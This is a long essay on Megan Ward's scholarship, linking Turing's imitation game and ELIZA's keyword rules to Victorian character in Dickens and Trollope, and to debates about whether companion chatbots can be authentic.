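# Megan Ward on the Turing test, chatbots and how Victorian characters seem human

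## The imitation game, ELIZA and the realist character

Megan Ward is a scholar of the Victorian novel at Oregon State University. In most of her work, she asks what makes something that is not a person seem like one. She studies characters in realist novels, who are made only of sentences but whom readers accept as plausible inhabitants of the ordinary world. She also studies machines that converse, from the thought experiments of the 1950s to the companion chatbots of the 2020s. Early theorists of artificial intelligence had to work out how a thing could seem human without being human, and Ward takes the unusual step of reading their ideas as a theory of character in novels.

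Ward has worked on this subject for more than a decade. Her article "Our Posthuman Past" (2013), which the history-of-science bibliography IsisCB lists under the journal *Configurations*, is about Victorian realism and cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of systems that correct themselves through feedback. Her book *Seeming Human* (2018) covers Elizabeth Gaskell, Margaret Oliphant, Anthony Trollope, Thomas Hardy and Henry James. In 2020 she wrote a chapter for the collection *AI Narratives* on Ada Lovelace, the Victorian commentator on Charles Babbage's planned computer. Computer scientists attribute to Lovelace the objection that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to do, but Ward argues that Lovelace's actual view was subtler. The 2025 essay *Can Chatbots Be Authentic?* is about whether conversational AI can offer real relationships and perhaps relieve loneliness.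 Ward is now finishing "Chatbots in Love", a book of essays on how the wish for intimacy has driven and limited the making of AI. Her October 2026 lecture *The Romance of Technology* traces the style of chatbots back to the fictional diary, a form from the eighteenth century.

### The imitation game

The Turing test began as a parlour game. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to ask whether machines can think, but he argued that relying on the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would reduce the question to an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question with a game.

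The first version of the game has three human players and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but this helps little because A can also claim to be the woman. If C asks about the length of his hair, for example, A can describe a shingled cut with nine-inch strands. Ideally, the players communicate by teleprinter so that C can't use their voices as clues.

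Turing then has a machine take A's part. He asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. This question replaces "Can machines think?"

Turing never says explicitly whether the interrogator still believes the task is to find the woman, and later in the paper he gives B's part to a man and assumes that the machine should answer as a man naturally would. In *EP 4.2*, a book chapter on ELIZA that he posted online, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) writes that some scholars think the gender game is essential, others think it is a distraction, and a third group treats it as a scoring device, in which the man's success rate sets the standard for the machine. The scoring reading fits the text best, since Turing's question is about how often the interrogator errs in each case. In the version that most people now know, gender plays no part, and a judge exchanges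 typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and must say which is the human.

The typed channel matters because it removes looks, skin and voice from the contest, leaving only text and somebody's reaction to it. Turing saw no reason to mark a machine down for failing to shine in beauty competitions. His specimen answers show what he thought good text would look like. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, claiming no talent for poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, although the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but a little further on he remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away through slow, inaccurate arithmetic. It follows that a machine pretending to be a man should be slow and inaccurate too, so on this account seeming human depends partly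 on having the right limitations.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He measured storage as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, or bits, so his figure comes to about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer of his day. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so one who is right 70 per cent of the time is still doing better than chance. Turing offered the figure as a prediction about progress, not as a pass mark, and his standard was the comparison with the man in the original game. He also predicted that by the end of the century, educated opinion would have shifted so far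 that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing thought one objection to the game was very strong, namely that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but do it so differently from a person that it loses. He replied that nobody need worry about this if a machine does play well. Losing the game is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't think. How much winning proves is an older and harder dispute because, as Wardrip-Fruin stresses, the game tests only surface behaviour and ignores how the machine works. That focus on behaviour has an obvious appeal for a critic of novels, since a character has no inner workings to inspect.

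### How ELIZA produced its replies

By the mid-1960s, a computer program could take part in a typed conversation. In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), a computer scientist at MIT, explained in full how his program worked, partly to dispel the illusion it created. Once an observer understands such a program, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". He named it after Eliza in *Pygmalion*, Bernard Shaw's play about a flower seller who learns to speak like a duchess, and noted drily that the relation of appearance to reality remained "in the domain of the playwright".

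ELIZA scans the user's input from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Some keywords have a rank, and a higher-ranked keyword replaces a lower-ranked one found earlier. Once the program has found a keyword, it discards everything after the next comma or full stop, so it only works on a single phrase or sentence. It then tries the chosen keyword's decomposition rules, which are templates for splitting the sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule has one or more reassembly rules for building a reply from those parts and some stock words.

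Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The keyword is "you", and the decomposition rule is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. Here the first 0 matches "It seems that" and the second matches "hate".

| Part | Template | Words matched | What happens to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | It seems that | dropped |
| 2 | YOU | you | becomes "I" |
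| 3 | 0 | hate | copied unchanged |
| 4 | ME | me | becomes "you" |

The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program prints the stock words and replaces the numeral with part 3, producing "What makes you think I hate you".

This would work with any other word in place of "hate", because the program doesn't use the word's meaning. Weizenbaum compared the method to a foreigner with a good ear and little English who catches only "you" and "me" and wants to appear interested. Small changes to the input can stop a particular rule from matching. "It seems that you hate" contains no "me", so the program falls back on a looser template such as (0 YOU 0), which fits any sentence with "you" in it. The stricter rule (0 YOU 1 ME) requires exactly one word between "you" and "me", so it would fail on "It seems you love and hate me".

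When the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or, under certain conditions, reuses something the user said earlier. This reuse produces the best moment in the conversation that Weizenbaum printed. The user has been talking about her boyfriend and then about her father, who is afraid of everybody, and types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and was reusing a phrase it had stored many lines before, but the question reads like a therapist making a connection.

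Weizenbaum chose to have ELIZA play a therapist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum noted that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the background knowledge and insight that the speaker then credits to the other party. People later named this tendency the ELIZA effect.

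### What the program was for

For about fifty years, hardly anyone could check Weizenbaum's account against his code. The programmer Bernie Cosell wrote a copy in the language Lisp soon after the 1966 paper, and it spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. A version in BASIC reached home computers from 1977. The original code was missing until 2021, when Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT.

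In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got ELIZA running again on software that imitates the IBM 7094 computer of the time. The restored program first held a conversation in December 2024. Using the script from the 1966 paper, with its misprints corrected, it reproduced the famous printed conversation except in two places, where this early version lacked features that the paper describes. This result mattered because the archive also held conversations that Weizenbaum had edited by hand. The team also found a serious bug that crashes the program when a user types a number, as in "you are 999 today".

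The code also explains a small oddity in the printed conversation. The user says that ELIZA is not very aggressive but does not want her to notice it, and ELIZA replies only to the first half, though no comma separates the two. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), the group behind the book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), report that the program treats the word "but" as a stopping point, a detail missing from the 1966 paper.

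Berry and colleagues' larger correction is to separate ELIZA from the therapist. ELIZA was a general system for running scripts, which were data files of keywords and rules. The therapist was one script, DOCTOR. Others in the archive include a mathematics tutor, a script for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital and a parody of Richard Nixon. Berry and colleagues count at least five major versions of the system. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used the later ones in their courses, but the source code for those is still missing. The recovered version has a working teaching mode, in which a user who types a plus sign can add or replace rules and save the result. This mode fits the program's name, since ELIZA was meant to improve under a teacher, like Eliza in *Pygmalion*.

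It is less certain how far Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as artificial intelligence. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum set out to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one, and that the spread of Cosell's copy then caused that confusion. Lane and colleagues, including Shrager, describe ELIZA as a platform for experiments on conversation between people and machines, but leave open whether it was an AI or "a bit of an anti-AI".

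They also call ELIZA the first program to embody Turing's test directly, but this is only loosely true. An ordinary session had no hidden human competing with the program and no judge who had to choose between them. Wardrip-Fruin is more accurate when he says that one could read Weizenbaum's paper as a long counterexample to Turing, because some users believed the program was thoughtful although its published rules contain no thought. Still, those users had come to talk about their troubles, and a suspicious interrogator would be much harder to convince. Turing's own sample question about adding two numbers would probably have crashed the recovered version. ELIZA is good evidence that a machine with very simple rules can seem human to someone who cooperates, though only weak evidence about what it would take to win the game as Turing set it.

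### Flat and round characters

Literary critics had their own test for lifelike figures well before 1950. In *Aspects of the Novel* (1927), the novelist E. M. Forster divided characters into flat and round. A flat character is built around a single idea and never surprises the reader. Forster's example was Mrs Micawber in Dickens's *David Copperfield*, about whom there is little to say except that she will never desert her husband. A round character, such as Becky Sharp in Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*, can surprise the reader convincingly. Forster considered a character who surprises without convincing to be still flat. He saw merit in flat characters, which readers recognise at once and remember for years, but he thought round ones the greater achievement.

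Like Turing's game, this test depends on an observer's reaction. If applied to machines, it would count ELIZA's question about the boyfriend as a round moment, because the question both surprises and convinces, even though a retrieval rule produced it.

Critics have usually tied Forster's distinction between flat and round characters to a historical account of the novel. Galvan writes in *Character* that "The scholarly story of Victorian character has long been a story of interiority", meaning the inner life that a text attributes to a person. Galvan points to an influential account by Deidre Lynch, who found that by the end of the eighteenth century the way people read characters had become a mark of class. Readers of taste set themselves apart from other readers by looking for depths beneath the surface. Novelists in turn developed ways of writing those depths, above all by having a third-person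 narrator adopt a character's own thoughts and phrasing without announcing it. On the usual account, types give way to individuals and flat characters to round ones over the nineteenth century, until Henry James can build a novel largely out of what one person notices. The British Society for Literature and Science's review of S. Pearl Brilmyer's *The Science of Character* quotes her list of the accepted hallmarks of the realist character: "interiority, individuality, and the capacity for intellectual and moral growth".

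If depth makes a character lifelike, as this history assumes, then repetition and predictability look like failures of realism, or like comic relief. Ward disputes this, and counts routine, predictability and even flatness among the features that make realist characters seem human. Brilmyer partly supports her, arguing that George Eliot, Hardy and other late-Victorian writers replaced the old hallmarks with more material qualities, such as plasticity and impulsiveness. But Brilmyer's case concerns the end of the period, so a defender of the standard history could accept it as a late change of direction. Ward's case is harder to reconcile with that history, because Gaskell and Trollope were writing in the middle of the century, when depth was supposedly becoming dominant.

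## Why mechanical traits can make a character lifelike

In *Seeming Human*, Ward argues that the usual history of character as a progression from flat to round leaves out much of what makes a character convincing. Her reasoning has four steps.

1. Early theories of artificial intelligence explain how a thing can seem human, and they don't require it to have an inner life.
2. Realist characters also seem human without having an inner life, because they consist only of words.
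3. Routine, predictability and even flatness help to produce this effect.
4. These traits are therefore part of realism, and critics are wrong to count them as failures of it.

The second step is easy to accept but doesn't prove much alone. Dorothea Brooke in George Eliot's *Middlemarch* has no inner life, but Eliot spends hundreds of pages describing one, and a reader may find Dorothea convincing because of those descriptions. A defender of the standard history can therefore accept that characters have no minds and still hold that written interiority makes them lifelike. Ward's argument thus depends mostly on the third step, which only evidence from the novels can support. She needs cases in which a character convinces readers partly by being repetitive or predictable, though interiority may matter too.

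The third step is somewhat plausible even outside fiction. People recognise their friends by their habits and stock phrases, and someone who always behaved unpredictably would probably seem unwell.

Ward argues that critics have treated mechanical behaviour as a fault in realism because it is the element they least want to identify as human. Steenbergh (2024), in *The Male Gaze and Masochism*, discusses a scene from Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* (1847) that illustrates this distaste. Jane, a governess, believes that her employer Rochester will marry someone else and still expect her to stay. "Do you think I am an automaton?—a machine without feelings?" she asks. Ward's explanation fits Jane's outburst, but it can't show that the critics are wrong, since they might dislike a trait and also be right that it makes for poor characters.

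### Feedback and prediction

Each of the book's four chapters pairs an aspect of character with an early theory of machines. In the first, Ward treats development in domestic novels as a feedback loop, the central idea of cybernetics. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value, switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference, and then measures again. A character could develop in much the same way. A young woman in a domestic novel might misjudge a neighbour, suffer socially for the mistake and judge more carefully afterwards, so that she grows through correction from outside. But a thermostat never changes its own set value, while heroines often end up wanting something different from what they wanted at the start. Feedback therefore explains how a character learns to live in a household better than it explains why her desires change.

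The second chapter, on predictability, draws on information theory, which the American engineer Claude Shannon set out in 1948. In *Charles Dickens in 1948*, a short essay she wrote while finishing the book, Ward applies the same theory to *Bleak House* (1853), Dickens's novel about a seemingly endless lawsuit.

Shannon measured the information in a signal by how hard it is to predict. A signal with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.15 bits if p = 0.9 and about 3.32 bits if p = 0.1. A signal that is certain carries no information. Meaning doesn't enter the formula, so a declaration of love and a laundry list carry the same number of bits if they are equally likely. The probability of a signal depends on what came before it. In English, a "u" is almost certain after a "q", so it adds almost no information. Shannon called this carry-over from earlier signals the "residue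 of influence".

He also showed that predictability can make nonsense look real. In the same paper, he printed strings of random letters and words. He ignored the patterns of English at first, then took more and more account of which letters and words usually follow which. The strings became more like English in appearance, though nobody had meant anything by them. This is probably the best support from information theory for Ward's third step.

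Many characters in *Bleak House* are flat by Forster's standard because they never surprise. Ward replies that Forster measured individuals and the secrets each has left to reveal, whereas Shannon's measure can apply to signals that pass through many people. She therefore traces an image and a catchphrase through the novel.

The image is a portrait of Lady Dedlock, an aristocrat with a hidden past. According to the plot summary in Literariness' *Analysis of Charles Dickens’s Bleak House* (2021), a lawyer's clerk named Guppy sees the portrait while touring her country house and finds the face strangely familiar. He has already met Esther Summerson, Lady Dedlock's daughter, although neither woman yet knows they are related. A printed annual reproduces the portrait, and another clerk, Jobling, hangs a copy on his wall. Guppy later speaks of Esther as the "image imprinted on my art", by which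 he means his heart. A picture that strangers hang on their walls begins to reveal Lady Dedlock's closest secret, although none of these people has had access to her thoughts. Ward concludes that the circulation of a superficial image can be a way of knowing someone intimately.

The catchphrase belongs to Harold Skimpole, who lives off his host, John Jarndyce. Skimpole claims not to understand money and calls himself a mere child, and early in the novel he gets Esther and her friend Richard to pay a debt so that he can avoid arrest. Before long, a reader can guess what he will say whenever a bill arrives. If the reader expects the word "child" with a probability of 0.9, hearing it adds only 0.15 bits. (The numbers are only an illustration, since Ward calculates nothing.)

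But the word "child" also turns up in less likely places. Charley, a girl who has to work like an adult, has a "graver childhood" than Skimpole's. The Smallweeds seem old at any age. Jarndyce compares Esther to the little old woman of a child's rhyme, adding that he doesn't mean Skimpole's. Skimpole neglects his own family, who are "all children", and abandons Jo, a homeless boy who really is a child. Lady Dedlock calls her maid Rosa "my child" while her own daughter lives elsewhere. Skimpole's predictable refrain means almost nothing when he uses it, but it prepares readers to notice the word when Dickens applies it to somebody else, and so creates connections that few of them would have expected.

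This reading of *Bleak House* is persuasive, but it uses Shannon's theory loosely. Shannon deliberately left meaning out, while the connections here depend on what "child" means, especially the contrast between a man who pretends to be a child and children whose circumstances don't let them be children. Ward also defends repetition here by showing that it leads to surprise, which Forster could have accepted, since he valued surprise too. In the book she makes the bolder claim that predictability itself helps characters seem human, and the essay offers less evidence for that.

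### Trollope and the art of imitation

The third chapter, "Trollope, Turing, and the Art of Imitation", is about flatness. Anthony Trollope wrote 47 novels, many of them while he was a senior official at the Post Office, and critics have often described him as a kind of machine. *Creative Trollope*, a chapter on his reputation, covers later critics who thought his genius, if he had any, bordered on automatism because it was habitual and lacked forethought. Trollope had given them evidence by reporting in his autobiography that he wrote with a watch in front of him, at 250 words every quarter of an hour. Ward's claim is about his characters, which needn't be mechanical just because he wrote mechanically.

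Trollope's contemporaries tended to find his characters very like real people, sometimes too much so. Daseler quotes an unsigned reviewer of *Rachel Ray* (1863) who wished that fiction would offer something besides "accurate likenesses of the common run of those whom we see or know". The complaint supports Ward's argument because it suggests that a character can be unsurprising and still seem real.

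Turing's game, in which the judge has only a witness's answers to go on, offers one explanation. Turing thought that people already judge one another in roughly this way. Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, notes his wry remark that we regard other humans as thinking beings by "polite convention". If so, a novelist can give a character the manners, habits and turns of speech by which people judge one another in daily life, and readers will treat the character as a thinking being by the same convention. Unlike Turing's judge, readers know from the start that the character is invented, but they still have to judge the character by what he or she says and does, as people judge their acquaintances.

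*Misidentification’s Promise*, another literary reading of the Turing test, puts more weight on the judge's mistakes. The article, which discusses Weizenbaum, the novelist Richard Powers and the interactive-fiction writer Emily Short, opposes the common use of the test to keep humans and machines apart. It argues that the mere possibility of a wrong guess makes both categories unstable. Ward uses Turing more constructively, to find out which features of an imitation make it succeed.

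Archdeacon Grantly in *Barchester Towers* (1857) is a good test case. He expected to succeed his father as bishop, but a change of government has brought in someone else. After meeting the new bishop, his wife and his chaplain, Mr Slope, Grantly walks out into the cathedral close and loses his temper. Trollope describes him as a steam engine, with smoke coming from under his hat and a safety valve that opens in time to prevent an explosion. Grantly exclaims "Good heavens!", looks up at the cathedral tower and says it again. When his mild companion Mr Harding says he doesn't think he will ever like Mr Slope, Grantly can only roar back "like him!", twice. Trollope reports almost no thoughts in this passage.

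In *Restructuring with Anthony Trollope*, Livesey (2023) recalls crying with laughter over this scene in 2021, while head of a department during a university reorganisation. Livesey recognised a fellow sufferer in Grantly. A character whom Trollope compares to a steam engine therefore seemed human enough for a professor to identify with him more than 160 years later, which is the kind of example Ward needs to support the argument.

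Livesey also gives a reason to doubt that the steam was enough alone. The novel opens with Grantly at his father's deathbed, and Livesey thinks this scene begins to turn him from the hostile enforcer of the previous novel, *The Warden*, into someone whose feelings matter. By the time he explodes, readers have to recognise his reaction "from the inside". If Livesey is right, the mechanical comedy works partly because Trollope had already given Grantly an inner life. Grantly's outburst supports the claim that mechanical traits help make a character lifelike, but it doesn't show that they are enough without that inner life.

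### Reading old novels through later theories

In the fourth chapter, on theories of artificial mind, Ward extends her argument to Thomas Hardy and Henry James. James is a particularly hard case for her because the standard history of interiority culminates with him.

By the 1870s, when both men were publishing fiction, Victorians had their own mechanical theories of mind. Steenbergh describes the biologist Thomas Huxley's proposal that humans are conscious automata. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which doesn't affect the engine's machinery. In George Eliot's sketch "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), the narrator fears that machines will replace people and will be more powerful because they have no consciousness "screeching irrelevantly". Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cautions against reading the sketch as a forecast, since Eliot makes both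 the narrator and his optimistic friend argue badly.

These examples raise a difficulty for Ward. If the Victorians had their own ideas about mechanical minds, a historian might prefer them to theories from the 1940s and 1950s that no Victorian novelist could have known. Livesey, for example, draws on the period itself, connecting Trollope's years of finding and fixing problems in Ireland's postal network to the way his characters matter for their part in a larger system. Eleanor Bold is central to the first two Barsetshire novels and then becomes a supporting character. Livesey's account is close to what Ward finds in *Bleak House* but doesn't rely on Shannon.

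Ward replies that a Victorian novel has more than one future. She is interested in the "other futures of the Victorian novel that are our pasts", including Shannon's theory, whereas critics usually ask how *Bleak House* relates to the present. She also suggests that literary forms may need theories from other histories.

Her reply is part of a wider dispute among scholars of the period. In 2015 a network called V21 published a manifesto against "positivist historicism", which it said does little more than "exhaustively describe, preserve, and display the past" (quoted in the column *Historicism, Presentism, Futurism*). Levine explains in *Historicism* that positivists rely on observation and assume a gap between the knower and the thing known. The British Society for Literature and Science shortlisted Ward's book for its 2018 prize, and Levine endorsed it on the publisher's page as a successful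 challenge to conventional views of historical method. Such endorsements are weak evidence, but this one may count for more because in the Dickens essay Ward had questioned Levine's own way of reading networks in fiction.

The strength of the reply depends on what Ward uses Shannon and Turing for. She calls information theory both an "afterlife" and a "model" of Dickens's characters. A model can be newer than the thing it explains, just as a doctor can use knowledge from the 1950s to diagnose an illness from the 1850s. It only has to fit and to explain something that period theories don't. Ward has a good case here, because a critic who wants to know why characters convince readers needs to know when an observer would take something for a person. Turing was asking that question, while Huxley was explaining what people are.

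The word "afterlife" also implies a historical connection, which is harder to defend. Ward doesn't trace any influence from Dickens to Shannon in the essay. A similar claim may be easier to make about modernist writers, who came only a few decades before cybernetics. In Modernism/modernity's *Recent Scholarship*, Paul Jaussen reviews a book by Heather A. Love, who finds feedback loops and data sets in modernist literature written before cybernetics had a name.

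### Women as automata

Steenbergh objects that Ward concentrates on the mind and overlooks sensation and the gendered body. Steenbergh writes about the "phantom automaton" in *Jane Eyre* and *Villette*. In the scene with Rochester, the phantom is the woman Jane would become if she stayed on as an employee and locked away her feelings. Jane imagines this figure, but Steenbergh argues that social rules and the male gaze create it. Miss Temple, the kind teacher at Jane's school, gives her an early model of the correct, self-controlled lady. On this account, a woman can become an automaton simply through the way other people see her. Steenbergh sees a similar gendering in today's voice assistants Siri and Alexa.

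Part of this objection rests on a misreading. Steenbergh reads Ward as saying that Victorian characters behave like programmed subjects and so represent AI, whereas Ward uses theories of AI to explain why characters seem human. Brontë is also not one of the five novelists Ward's publisher lists for the book. But Steenbergh has found a real gap. If seeming human depends on an observer, it matters who the observer is and what power he has. Grantly's predictable rages make him endearing, but he is a senior clergyman. If a governess behaved just as predictably, her employer might see her as useful household equipment. Turing deliberately left the body out of his game, so it does little to explain why Rochester might see a living woman as a machine.

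## What makes a chatbot authentic

Many users of companion chatbots see a person in a program, the opposite of what Rochester does. In *Can Chatbots Be Authentic?*, Ward asks whether a user's relationship with a chatbot could ever be real.

Ward begins with how chatbots are promoted. In April 2024, Meta added a chatbot with a humanlike persona to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A few months earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had predicted that many people would talk to AIs throughout the day by the end of the decade. Some enthusiasts hoped such programs would relieve loneliness, which the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had called an epidemic. But Ward points out that Murthy named online interaction as a key cause, because it takes time and attention away from people nearby. She therefore doubts that a good enough chatbot would repair the damage. Researchers often call a good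 enough chatbot "authentic", and she wants to know what they mean by that.

### Turkle's crisis of authenticity

Ward draws on Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who taught courses with Weizenbaum in the 1970s, to explain the dangers of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to feel that a program which returns plausible language understands or is human. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) argued that we have traditionally kept words like trust, empathy and love for relationships in which everyone involved can feel them. Someone who confides in a machine acts out both sides of the relationship. Other people may refuse to respond, but they are able to, whereas the idea that a machine cares in return is pure fantasy. Turkle saw a crisis because many people no longer seemed to mind the difference.

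Turkle uses the term "ELIZA effect" a little differently from Ward. Turkle thought that students confided in the program mainly because they distrusted the people who would have understood them. An MIT administrator told her that seeing a psychoanalyst was already like "going to a robot". A graduate student said she would trade in her boyfriend for a sophisticated Japanese robot if it produced caring behaviour. Turkle therefore sees the effect as at least as much about how people get on with each other as about software.

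Ward also attributes to Turkle the fear that whoever controls a bot, whether a scammer, a company or a government, could fool its users. The 2007 article contains no such list, and the closest remark in it is Weizenbaum's view that ELIZA won trust only by trickery. The danger is real but separate from Turkle's main complaint, because a con artist who has feelings can still manipulate people, and a machine without feelings could be run honestly.

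### Two research definitions

Ward next compares two studies that tried to define authenticity for chatbots. She presents the first as a case for making chatbots convincingly humanlike and the second as a move away from imitation.

The first, *Perceptions on Authenticity in Chat Bots* (Neururer, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018), drew on interviews with 12 of the 68 specialists in artificial intelligence or social ethics whom the researchers emailed. The interviews lasted 15 to 45 minutes, and the researchers sorted the experts' statements into five traits.

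| Trait | Statements | What the experts wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent purpose | 60 | The bot makes clear who owns it, what it is for and how it reaches conclusions |
| Learning from experience | 59 | It adapts to the user and the setting, and learns from mistakes |
| Human likeness | more than 50 | It has a consistent persona that a user can relate to |
| Conversational behaviour | 45 | It takes turns, picks up signals and keeps the talk moving |
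| Coherence | 22 | It remembers earlier exchanges and builds on them |

The counts measure how much the experts talked about each trait, not how much it matters. The researchers waver on which traits matter most. At one point they call human likeness and a transparent purpose the core requirements, and later they name coherence and learning as the main contributors.

Ward's summary matches only one row of this table. She quotes a doctoral student in machine learning, one of the interviewees, who wanted a bot to "create a human persona", but the experts talked slightly more about transparency. Only five people answered a follow-up survey, and they disagreed about whether a bot should seem human. Two thought this was unnecessary for a bot that only completes a task, and another thought it was potentially unethical.

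The second study, *Exploring relationship development with social chatbots* (Pentina, Hancock and Xie, 2023), used mixed methods to examine Replika, an app sold mainly as a companion. Ward quotes its definition of authenticity as the expectation that the chatbot "would evolve in its own unique way" through talking with its user. By this definition, a Replika can be authentic without resembling a person, as long as it becomes a companion that nobody else has. Ward calls such a chatbot a new original instead of a successful copy.

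The two definitions are closer than Ward suggests, since learning from experience was already one of the five traits in 2018. The newer definition also resembles the first chapter of her book, in which a heroine develops through correction from outside.

A user can easily be wrong about whether a machine has developed in this way. Turkle describes a study of 30 schoolchildren who took home Furbies, furry toy robots that all start by speaking "Furbish" and shift to English over time. Most of the children were convinced they had taught theirs to speak. When the toys began to break, most children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby cured. By the 2023 definition, these Furbies would look authentic to their owners, although their uniqueness came mostly from the children.

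Ward observes that both studies leave users to judge whether a chatbot is authentic. This is only loosely true of the 2018 study, because its experts were guessing what would work on users, and Neururer and colleagues list users' own understanding of authenticity as a subject for later research. One of their traits, transparency, also can't depend on a user's impression, because a bot could seem open about its purpose and satisfy its users while its owner hid the real purpose.

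### Love by telegraph

If users are the judges, their expectations matter, and Ward thinks these are much older than computers. For ELIZA to work, people in the 1960s must already have been willing to take text alone as a sign of a human being. She traces this willingness to the telegraph, which first let people converse at a distance in real time. Newspapers warned of what we would now call catfishing, and novelists saw the telegraph's romantic possibilities.

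Ward's example is *Wired Love*, an 1879 novel by Thayer, who had been a telegraph operator at a Boston hotel. The book sold well for a decade. Its heroine, Nattie Rogers, is a 19-year-old operator who starts talking to "C", an operator about fifty miles down the line. Their acquaintance starts badly when she transcribes "horse" as "hearse", but C jokes about it and they are soon talking every day.

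At first Nattie can't tell whether C is a man or a woman. She describes herself as "a tall young man", and C invites her to picture a blonde, fairy-like girl. Their exchange closely resembles Turing's parlour game, about seventy years early. But C isn't fooled, because he has learned to tell men from women by the way they tap the key. Thayer adds that all operators have their own manner with the key, as with the pen. This complicates Ward's account of the telegraph as removing the bodily traces that handwriting and voice leave in language, because operators could still detect some trace of the hand, which ELIZA's typed replies lacked.

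A man comes to Nattie's office and says he is C. He has greasy red hair, sham jewellery and a strong smell of musk, and he knows their private jokes. Nattie can't connect him with the witty person she knew on the wire. He says it is easier to talk on the wire because a fellow can pick things out of a book "without exercising his own brains". Sceptics now say much the same about language models. Nattie wonders whether her C was ever more than an unreal being made of borrowed words. She drops him and resolves never to take an interest in people again unless she knows all about them.

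The visit was a prank. About twenty offices shared Nattie's line and could hear everything on it. Ward explains that a jealous operator had been listening in. The real C, Clem Stanwood, later comes to a dinner in Nattie's lodgings and reveals himself by tapping Morse on a marble table with a pencil. She answers with a pair of scissors. He proves as attractive as his messages, and the couple give up Morse for ordinary talk, though Thayer prints her last lines in code.

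Ward takes two beliefs from this history: that true connection can happen through language alone, and that even conversation in person now feels mediated by technology, which makes it harder to connect. The dinner table scene fits the second belief, since two people in the same room are talking in code. The beliefs conflict because distance is the problem in the second, while words without bodies are the purest intimacy in the first. Both can still lead a person toward a chatbot, since someone who already feels remote from the people at dinner may not find a chatbot any more remote.

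Cooperman's review "Artificial Intimacy" (2026) describes a present-day example from Turkle's newest book, *Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines*. An eight-year-old in Chicago phones his grandparents in China and uses the same phone to talk to ChatGPT. He regards them all as personalities he can reach by phone. In his case, the phone seems to have much of the effect that Ward attributes to the channel.

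Ward's history probably explains only part of the attachment people feel to machines. Turkle earlier argued that some machines push "Darwinian buttons", meaning that eye contact or signs of interest set off responses that evolved for living creatures. Children as young as five bonded with the robots she studied, and they are unlikely to have learned to do so from a culture of disembodied text. Ward's explanation is more convincing for chatbots that only type, because they can't make eye contact. But although one popular novel can show that readers in 1879 had these expectations, it can't show that ELIZA's users inherited them.

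### The diary and the word "I"

In the summary of her October 2026 lecture on the diary origins of chatbot style, Ward describes the fictionalised diary as intimate, feminine and "unfolding in real time". Unlike a telegraph romance, it needs only one writer. Her recent example is *Go Ask Alice*, a novel by an adult, Beatrice Sparks, that was presented as the real diary of a 15-year-old drug user. Ward calls the result "a public fantasy masquerading as private feelings". The phrase would also suit a companion app that sends confessional messages to thousands of users at once.

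Turkle made a similar comparison. In the 1970s she thought ELIZA no more threatening than an interactive diary, because students could see how simple the program was and chose to talk to it as if it were a person. In Turkle's comparison the user keeps the diary, whereas Ward likens the chatbot to the diarist, which makes it easier to see why users might feel that somebody is confiding in them. This resemblance isn't enough to establish Ward's claim about influence, but the claim is at least plausible, since language models learn from huge quantities of existing writing, and some of that is probably diary fiction.

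Turkle now objects to machines that use the first person. Cooperman quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception". Novels suggest that this is too strong, because whether "I" misleads seems to depend on what the reader has reason to believe about the speaker. David Copperfield says "I" throughout Dickens's novel without deceiving anyone, because readers know that Dickens invented him. *Go Ask Alice* also uses "I", but it does deceive readers because it is presented as a real diary.

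Turkle has a good reply to this, which is that chatbots "demand to be treated as sentient and caring", while David Copperfield does not. She also thinks chatbots' agreeableness does harm. A chatbot soothes anxiety and affirms the user, while a friend sometimes disagrees and has their own needs. Turkle says chatbots therefore provide mirrors instead of relationships, and she fears that children who grow up with them won't learn to give as well as take, which clear labels on chatbots would do little to prevent.

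### Acknowledging the artifice

Ward concludes that authentic relationships with AI will acknowledge "the artifice of artificial intelligence" and become a new kind of relationship rather than copy human ones. This is surprising because *Seeming Human* took successful imitation as its model and Turing's game as one of its main sources.

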